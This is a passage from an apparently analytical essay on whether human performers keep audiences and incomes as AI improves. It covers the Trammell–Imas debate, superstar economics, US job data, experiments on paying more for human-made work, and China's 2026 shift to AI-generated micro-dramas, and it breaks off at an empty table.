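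Recent trends don't favour either side much. Performing arts, sports and museums made up 0.6% of GDP in 2016, rose to 0.7% before the pandemic, fell to 0.5% during it, and were back at 0.6% in 2023. On the wide definition, arts and culture grew by 6.6% after inflation in 2023, compared with 2.9% for the whole economy. Seven years that include a pandemic are too short a period to confirm or refute a claim about the very long run.

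### What Trammell and Imas said to each other

Imas answers that Trammell is asking about a distant future where machines accumulate without end, while his own claim is only about where spending and jobs will move in rich countries. He also rejects the idea that the decline of craftsmen since the Industrial Revolution proves that people don't value human work. Factory shirts and chairs met a basic need at a tiny fraction of the price of handmade ones when most households had little money to spare. Once everybody can easily afford the factory version, he expects spending to move back towards things people make.

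In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell replied that an overall forecast of labour's share has to include new products, which Imas's formal model leaves out. At any given time the rich spend more than the poor on human performance, and this seems to have been true since the Dark Ages. But people have become hundreds of times richer since then, and the share of spending that goes to human performers is still about zero. For the same reason, he thinks the habits of today's billionaires are a poor guide to the future. Nobody could have predicted how an American on $40,000 would spend money in 2026 by studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England.

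Imas rejected the comparison. He argued that the medieval rich had no cheap automated versions of most things, so we can learn little from their spending about what people choose when both human and automated versions are available. Today's rich can buy any mass-produced good and still favor human services. Trammell answered that this holds only until somebody invents products they like better, and that surveys of present spending can't test whether that will happen.

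Imas and Trammell disagree less about performers than it seems, because Imas's case rests mainly on care, teaching and hospitality. Trammell conceded that if medicine and café service count as partly relational, spending on the relational sector may have risen a great deal over the centuries, unlike spending on performers. That concession supports Imas's case for jobs such as nursing, but it doesn't weaken Trammell's claim about singers. Imas doesn't directly answer that claim, beyond listing live performers among the jobs he expects to last.

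By their June 2026 conversation with Patel, both had shifted their positions slightly. Imas granted that labour's share goes to zero if new machine-made products arrive fast enough and the variety of human services doesn't grow similarly. Trammell said his central prediction was that singers' share would be negligible, but added that "it could go either way".

### Football, chess and the robot workshop

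Trammell's clearest concessions concern competition between people. He acknowledges that audiences spend more in total on watching humans play chess than on watching computers play, and that it is hard to imagine them ever paying less to watch humans play football than to watch robots play. He also allows that a quintillion-dollar project, including systems with invented personalities and deliberate weaknesses, might not produce entertainment that people prefer to Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

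He doesn't think the argument depends on these cases, because most products with a distinctive identity have lost ground to newer ones. But he concedes more than he suggests, because sport is a considerable part of the current entertainment sector, and few other products have faced a machine rival as strong as the one chess players have had for decades.

A reader of the essay objected that human authenticity is part of what many services are, so a tantra workshop led by a robot would not be a tantra workshop at all. This is a good answer to anyone who expects robots to replace workshop leaders by imitating them, but Trammell already allows for it in his definition of a human-intrinsic good. His argument about time would apply even if no robot ever led a workshop, as long as people found something they would rather do with the weekend.

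The same reader's second point is a stronger challenge to the idea that audiences will prefer machine-made entertainment. People pay for experiences before they have them, so a company can use good advertising to sell a poor substitute for adventure or friendship. Customers may then get used to the substitute and come to like it. If so, audiences would be leaving human performers for something worse, and their spending would be a misleading measure of what they wanted. A performer who lost her audience this way would be no better off than one who lost it to better entertainment, but governments and audiences would have more reason to object.

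Another reader listed jobs that Trammell had overlooked, including coaches, sex workers, influencers whom fans want to meet in person, and human game show contestants. In a footnote, Trammell had written that people may invent plenty of new human performances, but only within the limits of what a human can do, while superintelligent machines could make a practically unlimited range of things. His argument is less certain than it sounds, because stand-up comedy, professional football and podcasting are all much newer than the Mongolian singers, and people are the whole attraction in each of them.

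### Which performers have most to fear

Trammell's conclusion depends mainly on how quickly new machine-made products are invented. If they stopped appearing, his first formula implies that nearly all spending would go to human performers. His argument also requires the new products to compete for the same hours as human performance and to improve faster than people can devise new kinds of performance. He does not assume that audiences will like human performers less, so experiments that find people willing to pay more for human work do not refute him. To do that, they would have to show that people would still pay the extra amount when the alternative is much better than today's films and games.

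Extras, audiobook narrators, session musicians and photographic models are in the worst position, because even the formula most favourable to human work does not help them. L includes only work that audiences value for being human. Work by an extra whom nobody would miss belongs with the machine-made goods in K, and its price falls as those goods become plentiful.

Novelists and screen actors come next. Audiences give their work hours of undivided attention at home, on the same devices that would deliver the new entertainment. Famous ones have a bond with their audience that might make an hour of their work worth more than the 1 in Trammell's formula, but an hour of machine-made entertainment could still become worth even more.

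Recorded singers face less competition for listeners' time, since people play songs while they drive or cook. Generated songs can still compete with them directly.

Stage actors and touring musicians compete with machine-made entertainment for people's evenings, but their audiences are partly paying for a night out with friends, which better entertainment at home may not replace. Athletes have the protection that Trammell himself concedes.

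His argument about time may apply least to performers who accompany another activity. A wedding band plays while the guests eat, talk and dance, so listening to it doesn't keep them from anything they would rather do.

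## The case that only a few performers are protected

Imas and Trammell disagree about how much audiences will spend on human performers. Other writers accept that audiences will keep paying, but ask how many performers can make a living from it. They expect a few famous people to earn most of the money, for reasons economists identified long before generative AI.

### How a small edge becomes a large income

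In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained superstar markets, where small differences in talent or fame bring very large differences in income. He thought these markets need two conditions.

Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Listening to several mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance", Rosen wrote in a line quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*. A performer can also serve a huge audience with about as much effort as a small one. Before the phonograph, most people never heard a better singer than the best in their town, but recordings let them all listen to Enrico Caruso.

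An invented example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose every listener values an evening with the best singer at $10 and one with the second best at $9. In a 500-seat hall, the best singer can charge $1 more per ticket and earn $500 more a night. Her rival still fills another hall, because the best singer can serve only 500 people.

Now suppose both singers make records that cost 50 cents a copy to produce. The rival cuts her price to 50 cents, and the best singer can still sell at just under $1.50. If a million people each buy one record, they all choose the best singer's. She earns nearly $1 million from the same $1 advantage, and her rival earns nothing. Real markets support more than one star because tastes differ and people buy more than one record, but the same pressure exists within each style of music.

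Live performance limits the effect because the experience eventually gets worse for each customer as a star sells more seats. Rosen noted that people would rather hear a concert in a moderate-sized hall than in Yankee Stadium.

*Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) describes disagreement over whether talent decides who becomes a star. Adler's own theory is that stars can emerge among equally talented artists. People get more enjoyment from artists they know more about and can discuss with friends, so they gather around whoever is already popular. If Adler is right, a more skillful machine would not easily displace an established star. But skill would not protect an unknown performer, and a synthetic character could also become a star if enough people talked about it.

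AI could also concentrate income further than recording did. Caruso had to sing each song once to record it, but a digital replica would let a film star appear in several advertisements at the same time, in languages she doesn't speak. Chinese studios already pay far more for a famous face than for an unknown one. A singer could use AI for her arrangements and backing vocals and release the songs under her own name. Her fans would still have their human star, but the arranger and the backing singers would lose their fees.

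### What television, touring and streaming did to earnings

Television provides a good test of Rosen's theory because American stations opened in different cities at different times in the 1940s and 1950s, and early stations made many of their own shows. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (2023), the economist Felix Koenig compared entertainers' pay in places that had a station and places that did not yet have one. He found that a new station raised earnings most at the very top and reduced them for entertainers below star level.

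Touring became more unequal too. The economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1% of performers took 26% of US concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003. This weakens the argument that live performance will spread money widely. Nobody can copy a concert, but recordings make a singer famous everywhere, and fame lets her fill arenas at high prices. Krueger's data came from concerts reported to the trade magazine *Pollstar*, so they leave out most bar and wedding bands.

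The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2022 that an artist with 12 million UK streams a year could expect to earn about £12,000 from them, and that fewer than 1% of artists had that many. Many of the rest are hobbyists who would never have had a record contract, so the percentage makes the profession look more unequal than it is, though £12,000 is still a small sum for 12 million streams.

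### How many people perform for a living

The United States has about 266,000 jobs for actors, musicians, singers, dancers and athletes, less than 0.2% of all jobs. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Actors* and *Athletes and Sports Competitors* with newer bureau figures republished by other sites: Wagedex's *Actor Pay* and *Musicians and Singers Pay*, officeblues' *Athletes and Sports Competitors*, workxyz's *Dancers* and O\*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*. Job counts are for 2025, except those for athletes (2024) and dancers (no stated year).

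| Occupation | Jobs | Median pay | Average pay | Expected change in jobs, 2025–35 | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 67,500 | $29.05 an hour | $58.29 an hour | none | 6,300 |
| Musicians and singers | 170,400 | $47.80 an hour | $60.46 an hour | +0.3% | 17,400 |
| Dancers | 9,060 | about $24 an hour | not available | slower than average | 1,600 |
| Athletes | 19,100 | $66,710 a year | $206,180 a year | faster than average | 2,200 |

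Most openings arise because somebody leaves the occupation, so they don't indicate growth.

A few very high earners can pull average pay far above the median, which is what the person in the middle earns. The average is twice the median for actors and three times the median for athletes. For musicians it is only about a quarter higher, but the pay survey covers just 36,180 of their 170,400 jobs because it leaves out the self-employed, who include many recording stars.

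Even the athletes' average probably understates what the stars make. At that average, the 15,070 athletes in the pay survey earned a total of $3.1 billion. The world's 100 best-paid athletes together earned $3.8 billion in the year to June 2018, according to *Forbes* figures in tutor2u's *The Economics of Superstars*. Those 100 come from many countries, and *Forbes* counts endorsements, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much money goes to very few people.

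Hourly pay also makes performers look better off than they are. To earn $60,000 a year at the median hourly rate, a musician needs about 24 paid hours every week and an actor about 40. But most acting jobs last between a day and a few months, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that actors often hold another job to make a living.

Union records show that few actors earn even a modest income from acting. During its 2023 strike, the American screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA said that only about one in seven members earned $26,470 a year from union work, the minimum to qualify for its health plan. The union's roughly 160,000 members include broadcasters and people who act only occasionally, so the proportion among those trying to act full time is probably higher.

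The ten-year projections are of little use for judging AI's effects. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau expects total US employment to grow by 3.5% by 2035 and mentions that generative AI may limit some jobs in arts, entertainment and sports. But it assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology moves much faster. It also has no data on which industries AI would change most. The flat projection for actors therefore assumes that the current pace of AI progress won't continue.

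### How many livings the money can support

The number of people who can make a living from performing depends on how pay is divided as well as on how much audiences spend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audiences spend $50 billion a year on human performers and that all of it reaches them as pay. If everyone earned $60,000, the money would support about 833,000 performers. If a small elite took $30 billion, the remaining $20 billion would support about 333,000 at the same pay. Audiences would value human performance as much in both cases, but about 500,000 fewer people could make a living from it.

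Growth in spending does not necessarily help performers outside the elite. If total spending doubled to $100 billion while the elite's share rose from 60% to 80%, the others would still have $20 billion to divide, enough to provide a living for the same 333,000 people. They gain as a group only if spending grows faster than their share of it shrinks.

AI can also reduce the money that goes to performers outside the elite. If AI took over the anonymous recorded work that provided $5 billion of their $20 billion, the remaining $15 billion would support 250,000 people.

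### Niche work alongside mass unemployment

People who expect AI to replace most workers often accept that some jobs will survive because customers want a human, but they think there will be too few of these jobs. In *A World Without Work* (2020), the economist Daniel Susskind asks readers to imagine "a world without enough work for everyone to do" instead of one with no work at all. On this view, a thriving concert business could exist alongside mass unemployment. Fame is partly a matter of rank, so the number of famous people cannot grow to match the number of unemployed.

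Mass unemployment would also hurt the performers who kept their jobs, because their audiences would have less to spend. If spending on performers in the example fell to $35 billion and the elite still took 60%, the remaining 40% would support only about 233,000 people. Taxes and public payments could keep audiences spending, so the outcome depends on how governments distribute the gains from AI and on what audiences like.

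Imas's argument about rising incomes suggests a reply. If ordinary goods become cheap, households with money to spare may hire a band for a birthday, join a choir with a paid director or go to the local theatre more often. A star can't play at every birthday and would charge too much for most of them. Unknown performers who work in person therefore compete in thousands of small local markets, where Rosen's second condition barely applies and one of them may be the best-known singer in town.

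The projections give this reply some support, though less for performers than for other local workers. O\*NET OnLine lists exercise trainers and fitness instructors as growing much faster than average, with 68,000 openings a year, compared with 27,500 for the four performing occupations combined. So employers expect to hire many more people to work with customers face to face, but mainly as trainers.

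Local demand for musicians also depends on institutions that may be shrinking. In 2024, 47% of musicians and singers worked for themselves, and another 35% worked for religious, civic and similar organizations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers*. The bureau expects interest in live music to support employment, but thinks lower church participation and smaller classical audiences may slow job growth. Richer households would have to hire many more musicians for private events to make up for any lost church jobs.

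I think the reply is convincing for performers who appear in person, but much less so for extras and others who work only in recordings.

### Telling AI apart from other causes

Even if the middle of the profession is shrinking, AI may not be the reason. The bureau expects television and film companies to focus on profit instead of making more programs, and says AI may replace some actors in certain subfields, but it does not estimate the size of either effect. Producers may also be moving work to cheaper countries.

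Each of these causes should affect jobs differently. If streaming companies are ordering fewer series, then actors, lighting technicians and costume staff should lose work together, wherever the companies film. If production is moving abroad, American jobs should fall while jobs on similar productions rise elsewhere. If AI is the cause, the amount and location of filming should stay the same, but the number of extras and small-part actors hired for each day of shooting should fall.

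The most useful statistic would be the number of paid days for extras and small parts per day of shooting, broken down by budget and country. Accounting and payroll firms officially employ about 8% of American actors, and their records could supply much of this data. Fully generated films would need a separate measure because they have no shooting days. A shift toward them would show up as fewer total filming days while the number of new releases held steady.

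Audiobook narrators are another test, because their fees depend little on how many series a streaming company orders or where it films them. A sudden fall in those fees would be easier to attribute to synthetic voices.

Median pay is a poor guide to how protected an occupation is, because it can rise while the occupation shrinks. An older edition of the bureau's *Musicians and Singers* listed a median of $28.15 an hour and 187,600 jobs in 2018. By 2025 the median had risen by about 70%, to $47.80, and the number of jobs had fallen by 9%. Part of the increase may have come from badly paid musicians giving up, much as the surviving travel agents moved upmarket. Jobs had already fallen to 169,800 by 2024, when song generators were still new, so the pandemic and falling church attendance are more likely explanations than AI.

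To find out whether middle-earning performers are disappearing, researchers would have to follow the same performers' tax records over several years and count how many still earn a living. They would also need to separate live fees from recording fees, since AI should reduce recording fees first.

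## Do people pay more when they know a human made it?

Whether performers keep their audiences depends partly on how much buyers value a human maker. Ordinary sales figures can't measure this, since a singer may outsell a song generator just because her songs are better. Researchers instead offer two groups of people the same kind of product, some made by humans and some by AI, and tell only one group who made each. If human work does better in the group that was told than in the other, people in that group value the maker as well as the product.

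### A market in one-minute computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made this comparison with real money. They ran three preregistered studies with 1,025 Americans and put more than 1,600 newly made computer games on sale.

In the first study, 296 people acted as both makers and buyers. Each maker received a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks or a paddle and ball, and had three rounds of messages to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it. The agent wrote all the code, so the human supplied only ideas and judgement. To get games with no human designer, Conlon and Schwardmann asked a language model to make the same basic games more creative, engaging and fun, and passed its single reply to the same coding agent. Unlike the language model, the humans could play their game between rounds and change what they disliked.

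Buyers tried a game and then named the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic version. A spinner picked a random price between $0 and $1. If that price was below the buyer's figure, she paid the spinner's price out of her earnings and played the game. Otherwise she paid nothing and played the basic version.

These rules make it pointless to exaggerate or haggle. Suppose the game is worth 40 cents to a buyer. If she says 60 and the spinner stops at 50, she has to pay 10 cents more than the game is worth to her. If she says 20 and it stops at 30, she misses a bargain. The maker received the amount the buyer named, so both had money at stake.

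In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games AI designed alone and 37 cents for games amateurs designed with AI. Conlon and Schwardmann then had 180 professionals (video-game workers, graphic designers and content creators) make games and recruited 549 new buyers to bid on them. The professionals' games also drew lower bids than the AI's, though the gap was smaller than it had been for the amateurs. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. The AI's instructions to the coding agent averaged 235 words, against 89 for professionals and 60 for amateurs, so the AI may have done better by including more ideas.

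The makers had not expected this. Amateurs predicted that their own game would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

Knowing who designed a game made almost no difference to the bids. Buyers bid more for the AI's games by 6.8 cents when they didn't know the designer and by 6.0 cents when they did. The informed buyers recalled the label correctly for 93% of the games. The uninformed buyers had not guessed who designed which games, since they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human games 58%. Conlon and Schwardmann also told some of the later buyers that the human designer would receive the sum they bid, and told others that their bid would not affect the designer's pay. Bids in the two groups were about the same, even though buyers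 in the first group could have helped the designer by bidding high.

Buyers may still have offered more for a human designer. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents on the difference between 6.8 and 6.0, so the premium could be as much as 6 or 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what buyers offered for human games. The AI kept a clear lead among buyers who knew who had designed the games, which rules out a premium large enough to put the human designers ahead.

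The label also described the human designer as having worked with an AI, so buyers were choosing between some human involvement and none. They might have paid more for a game made without AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann think their result applies to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure that it extends to superstar markets such as music and books, and they can't rule out a stronger preference for human work when buyer and maker know each other. Their buyers chose between the work of an anonymous stranger and that of a machine, for one minute of play. Among performers, audiobook narrators and session musicians are in roughly the same position as that stranger.

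### The penalty for disclosing AI

Experiments that ask people to rate work rather than pay for it usually find that they rate AI work lower. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists studies in which an AI label made people think less of paintings, music and news headlines, including one study at an art fair.

The largest set of such experiments is on creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, a total taken from the abstract reprinted in National Affairs. Participants read samples written with ChatGPT, and the experimenters varied what they said about the author. Disclosing AI lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. At that rate, a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

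Readers also rated a text lower when they believed that a person had written it with AI's help. The lower ratings were statistically associated with a feeling that the text was less authentic. Raj and his co-authors tried several remedies suggested by earlier research, but none removed the penalty.

Raj, Berg and Seamans found a milder effect in their first results. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), the AI label made no meaningful difference to how people rated short stories and hurt only emotional poems written in the first person. They took this to mean that people object when a machine produces something they regard as distinctly human. By that reasoning, people would object to a confessional song from an AI singer, but probably not to AI background music for a cooking video. The later experiments found the penalty across many kinds of writing, which makes it harder to predict what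 people will object to. Raj and his co-authors leave open whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes more common.

Ratings don't measure price, but if a 6.2% drop in ratings meant an equal drop in price, an audiobook worth $10 to a listener with a human narrator would be worth $9.38 with a synthetic one. If the human narrator added $3,000 to production costs, the publisher would need to sell nearly 5,000 copies to recover that cost at 62 cents a copy.

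Labelling a work as human-made or AI-made could lower the value of AI work or raise the value of human work. Yunhao Zhang of the Psychology of Technology Institute and Renée Gosline of MIT found only the second effect, MIT Sloan reports. People who knew the source favoured human-made content but did not think worse of AI content. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, found effects in both directions. In their six experiments, which Columbia Business School says ran from 2017 to 2023 with 2,965 participants, people judged the skill and monetary value of images with different labels. They valued a work less when it was labelled as AI-made, and they thought more highly of human work when they compared it with AI work. Work that a human had made with AI fell in between.

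For performers, it matters whether the label mainly raises what people will pay for human work or lowers what they will pay for AI work. In the first case, a singer gains by proving that she is human, and her gain may grow as generated songs become more common. In the second, companies selling generated songs gain by not disclosing that AI made them.

Creators can easily hide their use of AI, because people are poor at spotting it and tend to assume that a human made whatever they enjoy. *Beauty Is Human* states its main finding in its subtitle, "When People Love AI-Generated Art, They Think a Human Made It". People can also distrust work made without AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written text mainly in places where they believe that some of the content comes from AI and some does not. A musician who uploads her own recordings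 to a streaming service full of generated tracks may lose some listeners' trust even if she used no AI.

### When people have to pay

Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025) found that people rated a short story lower when it was labeled as written by AI, but were willing to pay just as much to finish reading it. Ratings are free, so people may use them to express disapproval that they would not pay to act on. In *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (2025), Abel and Johnson also report that almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for an AI story.

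In *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production* (2025), Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker reached a similar conclusion from laboratory auctions of art prints. They then planned a larger test outside the laboratory with Timo Heinrich of Hamburg University of Technology, and set out its design in *Valuing AI Art* (2026) before running it.

The design removes differences in quality before anyone bids. The researchers collected human pictures from art students, a university library and a museum in Bremen, and generated others with Midjourney. They planned to show the pictures unlabelled to several hundred people and keep only those whose origin people could not guess better than chance. Another group would say how much they might pay for each picture, so that the researchers could pair each human picture with an AI picture of similar appeal. They repeated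 the procedure with haiku printed on mugs.

About 1,068 people would then take part in ten auctions each, in groups of four with £12 apiece to spend. The highest bidder would win the item but pay only the second-highest bid. Bidding less than an item is worth to them could lose bidders the item but wouldn't lower the price they pay, so it makes sense to bid its full value to them. Each person would bid only on human-made items or only on AI-made ones, and would know which.

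Lane and his co-authors predicted lower bids for AI work on both prints and mugs. They chose a sample size to detect a gap of about 58 pence, so the experiment could easily miss a premium of 10 or 20 pence. Their working paper appeared in July 2026, and Hamburg University of Technology's announcement gives its title as *A Silver Lining?*, with a question mark where the earlier title had a "no". The change suggests a less clear-cut result than in 2025, but it doesn't show how much a narrator's name on the cover is worth.

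*The Creativity of AI* (2026) describes another auction experiment, which compared human artists' commissioned drawings with versions that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from them. Participants rated the AI drawings as more creative and bid more for the AI landscapes. They liked the detail, composition and colour, and the software's mistakes did not put them off.

### Prints, spectacles and tattoos

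Human makers have a bigger advantage when the product is scarce or expresses something about its owner. Graelin Mandel and Imas had people bid for physical art prints, and varied both how much AI had contributed and how many copies existed. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-made print 21% more. Mandel and Imas think bidders saw the AI print as something anyone could reproduce, no matter how few copies the seller promised.

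This is the best evidence from bids for Imas's argument, but it applies to performers only when they sell something scarce, such as a concert seat or a song for one couple's wedding. The 44% and 21% figures measure only the effect of scarcity, so they don't show that people would pay more for human work that is freely available.

In four studies published in 2021 and summarized by Knowledge at Wharton, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni compared "symbolic" purchases, which express a person's tastes or identity, with purely practical ones. At the same cost, participants preferred eyeglass lenses made by machines, which they expected to be more uniform, and frames made by people, because they wanted their glasses to be unusual.

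The researchers also asked people to imagine having a tattoo applied or removed, either by a human or by a robot under human supervision, and told them the result would be identical. People preferred the human in both cases, but they were much more willing to let the robot remove a tattoo than apply one. Puntoni expects the preference to last and perhaps grow as machines do more.

Music and films are partly symbolic, since people build an identity around a band but rarely around the music in a lift. Granulo and his co-authors' results would therefore suggest an advantage for performers whose fans identify with them. But their participants made hypothetical choices at a fixed price, so nobody had to pay more for the human version.

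### What marketplaces sell

Marketplaces that list human and AI work side by side show how buyers behave outside experiments. CGTrader, which sells 3D models for use in architecture, video and games, began accepting AI-generated models in 2025. According to *Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets* (Rogelberg, 2026), about one in six models uploaded from June 2025 to May 2026 was AI-generated, but those models made up only 2.6% of sales and earned $1 of every $90 in revenue. On average, each sale of an AI-generated model brought in less than half as much as the sale of a human-made one.

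CGTrader attributes its customers' apparent strong preference for human work to quality. Dalia Lasaite, its chief executive, told Rogelberg that buyers want very high quality and for now find it in human-made models. Only 5% of customers had tried an AI model and found it worked well, while 20% had tried one and found it inadequate. An architect who needs a chair for a rendering cares whether the file works, and will probably switch once AI files work too. Human-made models had also been on sale for years in a catalogue of more than two million, so part of the gap may come from the AI models' late arrival.

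By contrast, buyers on one image marketplace bought AI images even though they could see that the images were labeled as AI-made. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared sales before and after the site began to allow AI images, which sellers had to label, using data on 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers. Total sales rose and human creators fared worse, according to Waikar (2025) in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

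Sueyoul Kim, Ginger Zhe Jin and Eungik Lee study the same problem in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, a January 2026 working paper listed by National Affairs. They use data from Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their work and most visitors look at it for free. Human artists there compete with AI more for attention than for payment, so they can lose admirers or stop posting even if prices don't fall.

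Mobile apps are another case where supply has grown faster than interest. Dennis Zhang, a professor of marketing and operations at Washington University in St. Louis, told Rogelberg that AI coding agents had increased the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026. The number of apps with more than ten reviews fell significantly over the same period. He has not shown that AI caused the fall. If it did, the reason might be that buyers value human work, or that beginners made the new apps.

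### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their headlines, because they varied several conditions at once.

| Experiment | Product | What people gave | Effect of knowing or varying the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Computer games | Real money | AI's lead barely changed |
| Abel and Johnson | A short story | Real money and ratings | Lower ratings for AI, same payment |
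| Lane and colleagues (2025) | Art prints | Real money | Indifference |
| Mandel and Imas | Art prints, scarce or not | Bids | Scarcity added 44% to human work, 21% to AI work |
| Raj and colleagues | Stories and poems | Ratings | 6.2% lower for AI |
| Horton and colleagues | Images | Ratings and stated values | Lower for AI, higher for human work beside it |
| Granulo and colleagues | Glasses, tattoos | Imaginary choices | Preference for humans in symbolic products |

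The clearest pattern is that people penalize AI work when they only have to give an opinion, but mostly don't when they have to pay. Part of the difference is probably that people can say they prefer human work without spending any money on it. The size of the experiments may also explain part of it. If buyers of the computer games had cut their bids for AI work by the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found in ratings, those bids would have fallen by about 3 cents. Conlon and Schwardmann's margin of error was twice that. So a small premium for human work could exist in both studies, with only the ratings study precise enough to detect it.

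A small premium for human work also matters only when the products are about equally good. Experiments that put two labels on one picture, or promise an identical tattoo, make quality equal by design. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, the AI's games were better, and buyers would have had to value human involvement at 27% extra to make up the difference. On CGTrader, the AI-made 3D models were worse, so human designers needed no premium. As generators improve, performers whose audiences only slightly prefer humans will lose that protection first.

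The evidence for a human premium is stronger for things that belong to one person, such as a single print or a tattoo, than for a game file or a story that is the same for everyone who downloads it. Live performance is more like the print or tattoo than recorded performance is, because each show happens once and only the people in the room experience it.

### Famous makers

In all of these experiments, buyers compared a machine with a stranger (an art student, a freelancer or another volunteer), whereas a performer's fans compare it with someone they have followed for years.

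Collectors at a 2025 Christie's sale of AI art evidently didn't mind the AI when they knew the artist. The sale raised $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). A work by Refik Anadol, a well-known artist who builds his pieces with AI, sold for the top price of $277,200, which was 38% of the total. Opponents had published an open letter calling on Christie's to cancel the sale.

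Buyers may not even need the artist to be human. Columbia Business School notes that a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot, sold for $1.08 million in November 2024. Ai-Da has a name, a face and a story that journalists like to tell, and the buyer also got a piece of history. One sale is weak evidence of what the hundredth robot portrait would sell for, but it fits Adler's theory that fame grows when people talk about the artist.

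*Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) came closest to putting a price on a known maker. It used a conjoint study, in which people choose repeatedly between bundles of features and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature is worth. One feature was whether an AI work imitated a named artist's style. The study measured how much the artist's name adds to the value of AI output, which is useful for deciding what a company should pay an artist it imitates, but it didn't measure whether people would prefer the artist's own work.

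No published experiment appears to have offered people a performer they already know against an AI of equal quality, at prices they actually pay. In such an experiment, a singer could record a new song, and an AI system could produce another that strangers liked just as much. Fans and strangers would then bid on both songs under the rules of the spinner, some with labels and some without. The extra amount strangers bid for the singer's song when it was labeled would be the premium for any human performer, and any further amount from fans would be the value of this particular singer. The experiment would be simple to design, but persuading a famous singer to take part would be hard, since she would gain little from learning that her fans would pay only slightly more for her work.

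## Do viewers need human actors on screen?

The buyers in those experiments compared a machine with a stranger for a few minutes. Chinese viewers have faced a similar choice daily since early 2026, when producers of micro-dramas began replacing actors with AI-generated characters on a large scale. A micro-drama is a serial made for phones, with dozens of episodes of a few minutes or less. Film and television companies elsewhere have rarely given a generated character a leading role, so most of the evidence on whether viewers mind watching them comes from China.

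### The live-action boom

Producers released about 33,000 micro-dramas in 2025, around 50% more than in 2024, and nearly 700 million people watched them, according to China Daily (2026). In Hengdian, a town of film sets in Zhejiang province, 4,016 crews started shooting micro-dramas in 2025, more than three times the 2024 number, according to 央广网's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026), a report from China's national radio broadcaster. Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) reports that the sets were so close together that actors could hear the lines from the next production. Cheng Qiao, who played leading and supporting roles, earned 800 to 1,500 yuan (roughly $120 to $220) a day, and more than 10,000 yuan in a good month.

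Inland cities competed on price. One base in Zhengzhou fitted more than 50 sets, including banquet halls, hospitals and subway platforms, into about 10,000 square metres. It served over 2,600 production teams after opening in April 2025, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Peking University economists 张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) estimated in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, including crews. In February 2026, they expected the market to keep growing and create more jobs.

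Few micro-drama actors were famous. Dai Zongqi, an actress at Hengdian, says in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026) that some had earned 40,000 to 50,000 yuan a day but most got the bare minimum. The columnist 侯 (2026) writes in *AI短剧狂飙40万部，“电子泔水”喂饱全民* that the stories follow a formula, with a thrill every minute and a reversal every three. Viewers were mostly following plots acted out by people they didn't know, which is about the easiest kind of screen acting for AI to replace.

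### What changed in February 2026

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese version Douyin, released a video generator called Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. ByteDance also owns Hongguo, the country's largest micro-drama app, which had been guaranteeing many producers a payment for each live-action series. Late that month Hongguo stopped doing so for mid-sized live-action producers, according to a summary on Caixin's site. An AI system wrote that summary, and its timeline of events includes items about the war in Ukraine, so it is poor evidence by itself. But a Hengdian actor, Li Jiao'e, also blamed stricter buying by the platforms for his lost work, in Resonate's *Are China’s Viral AI Microdramas Helping or Hurting Film?*

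Producers in China released about 128,000 micro-dramas between January and March 2026, nearly four times as many as in all of 2025. More than 95% were AI-generated, according to figures from the trade body, the China Netcasting Services Association, cited in *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *AI generated over 95% of China's new microdramas in Q1 2026* reports that this share counts only shows made without cameras or live actors, which excludes filmed shows with AI effects.

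Micro-drama producers have moved to AI quickly mostly because of cost. In *China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma, 2026), Wu Qiang, who runs a production company in Xi'an, says actors' pay used to take more than 300,000 of the about 400,000 yuan he spent on an 80-episode series. Tang's figures are for a standard 60 episodes, and *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* (Xu, 2026) quotes an industry column on a 100-minute show.

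| Source | Series | With actors (yuan) | With AI (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
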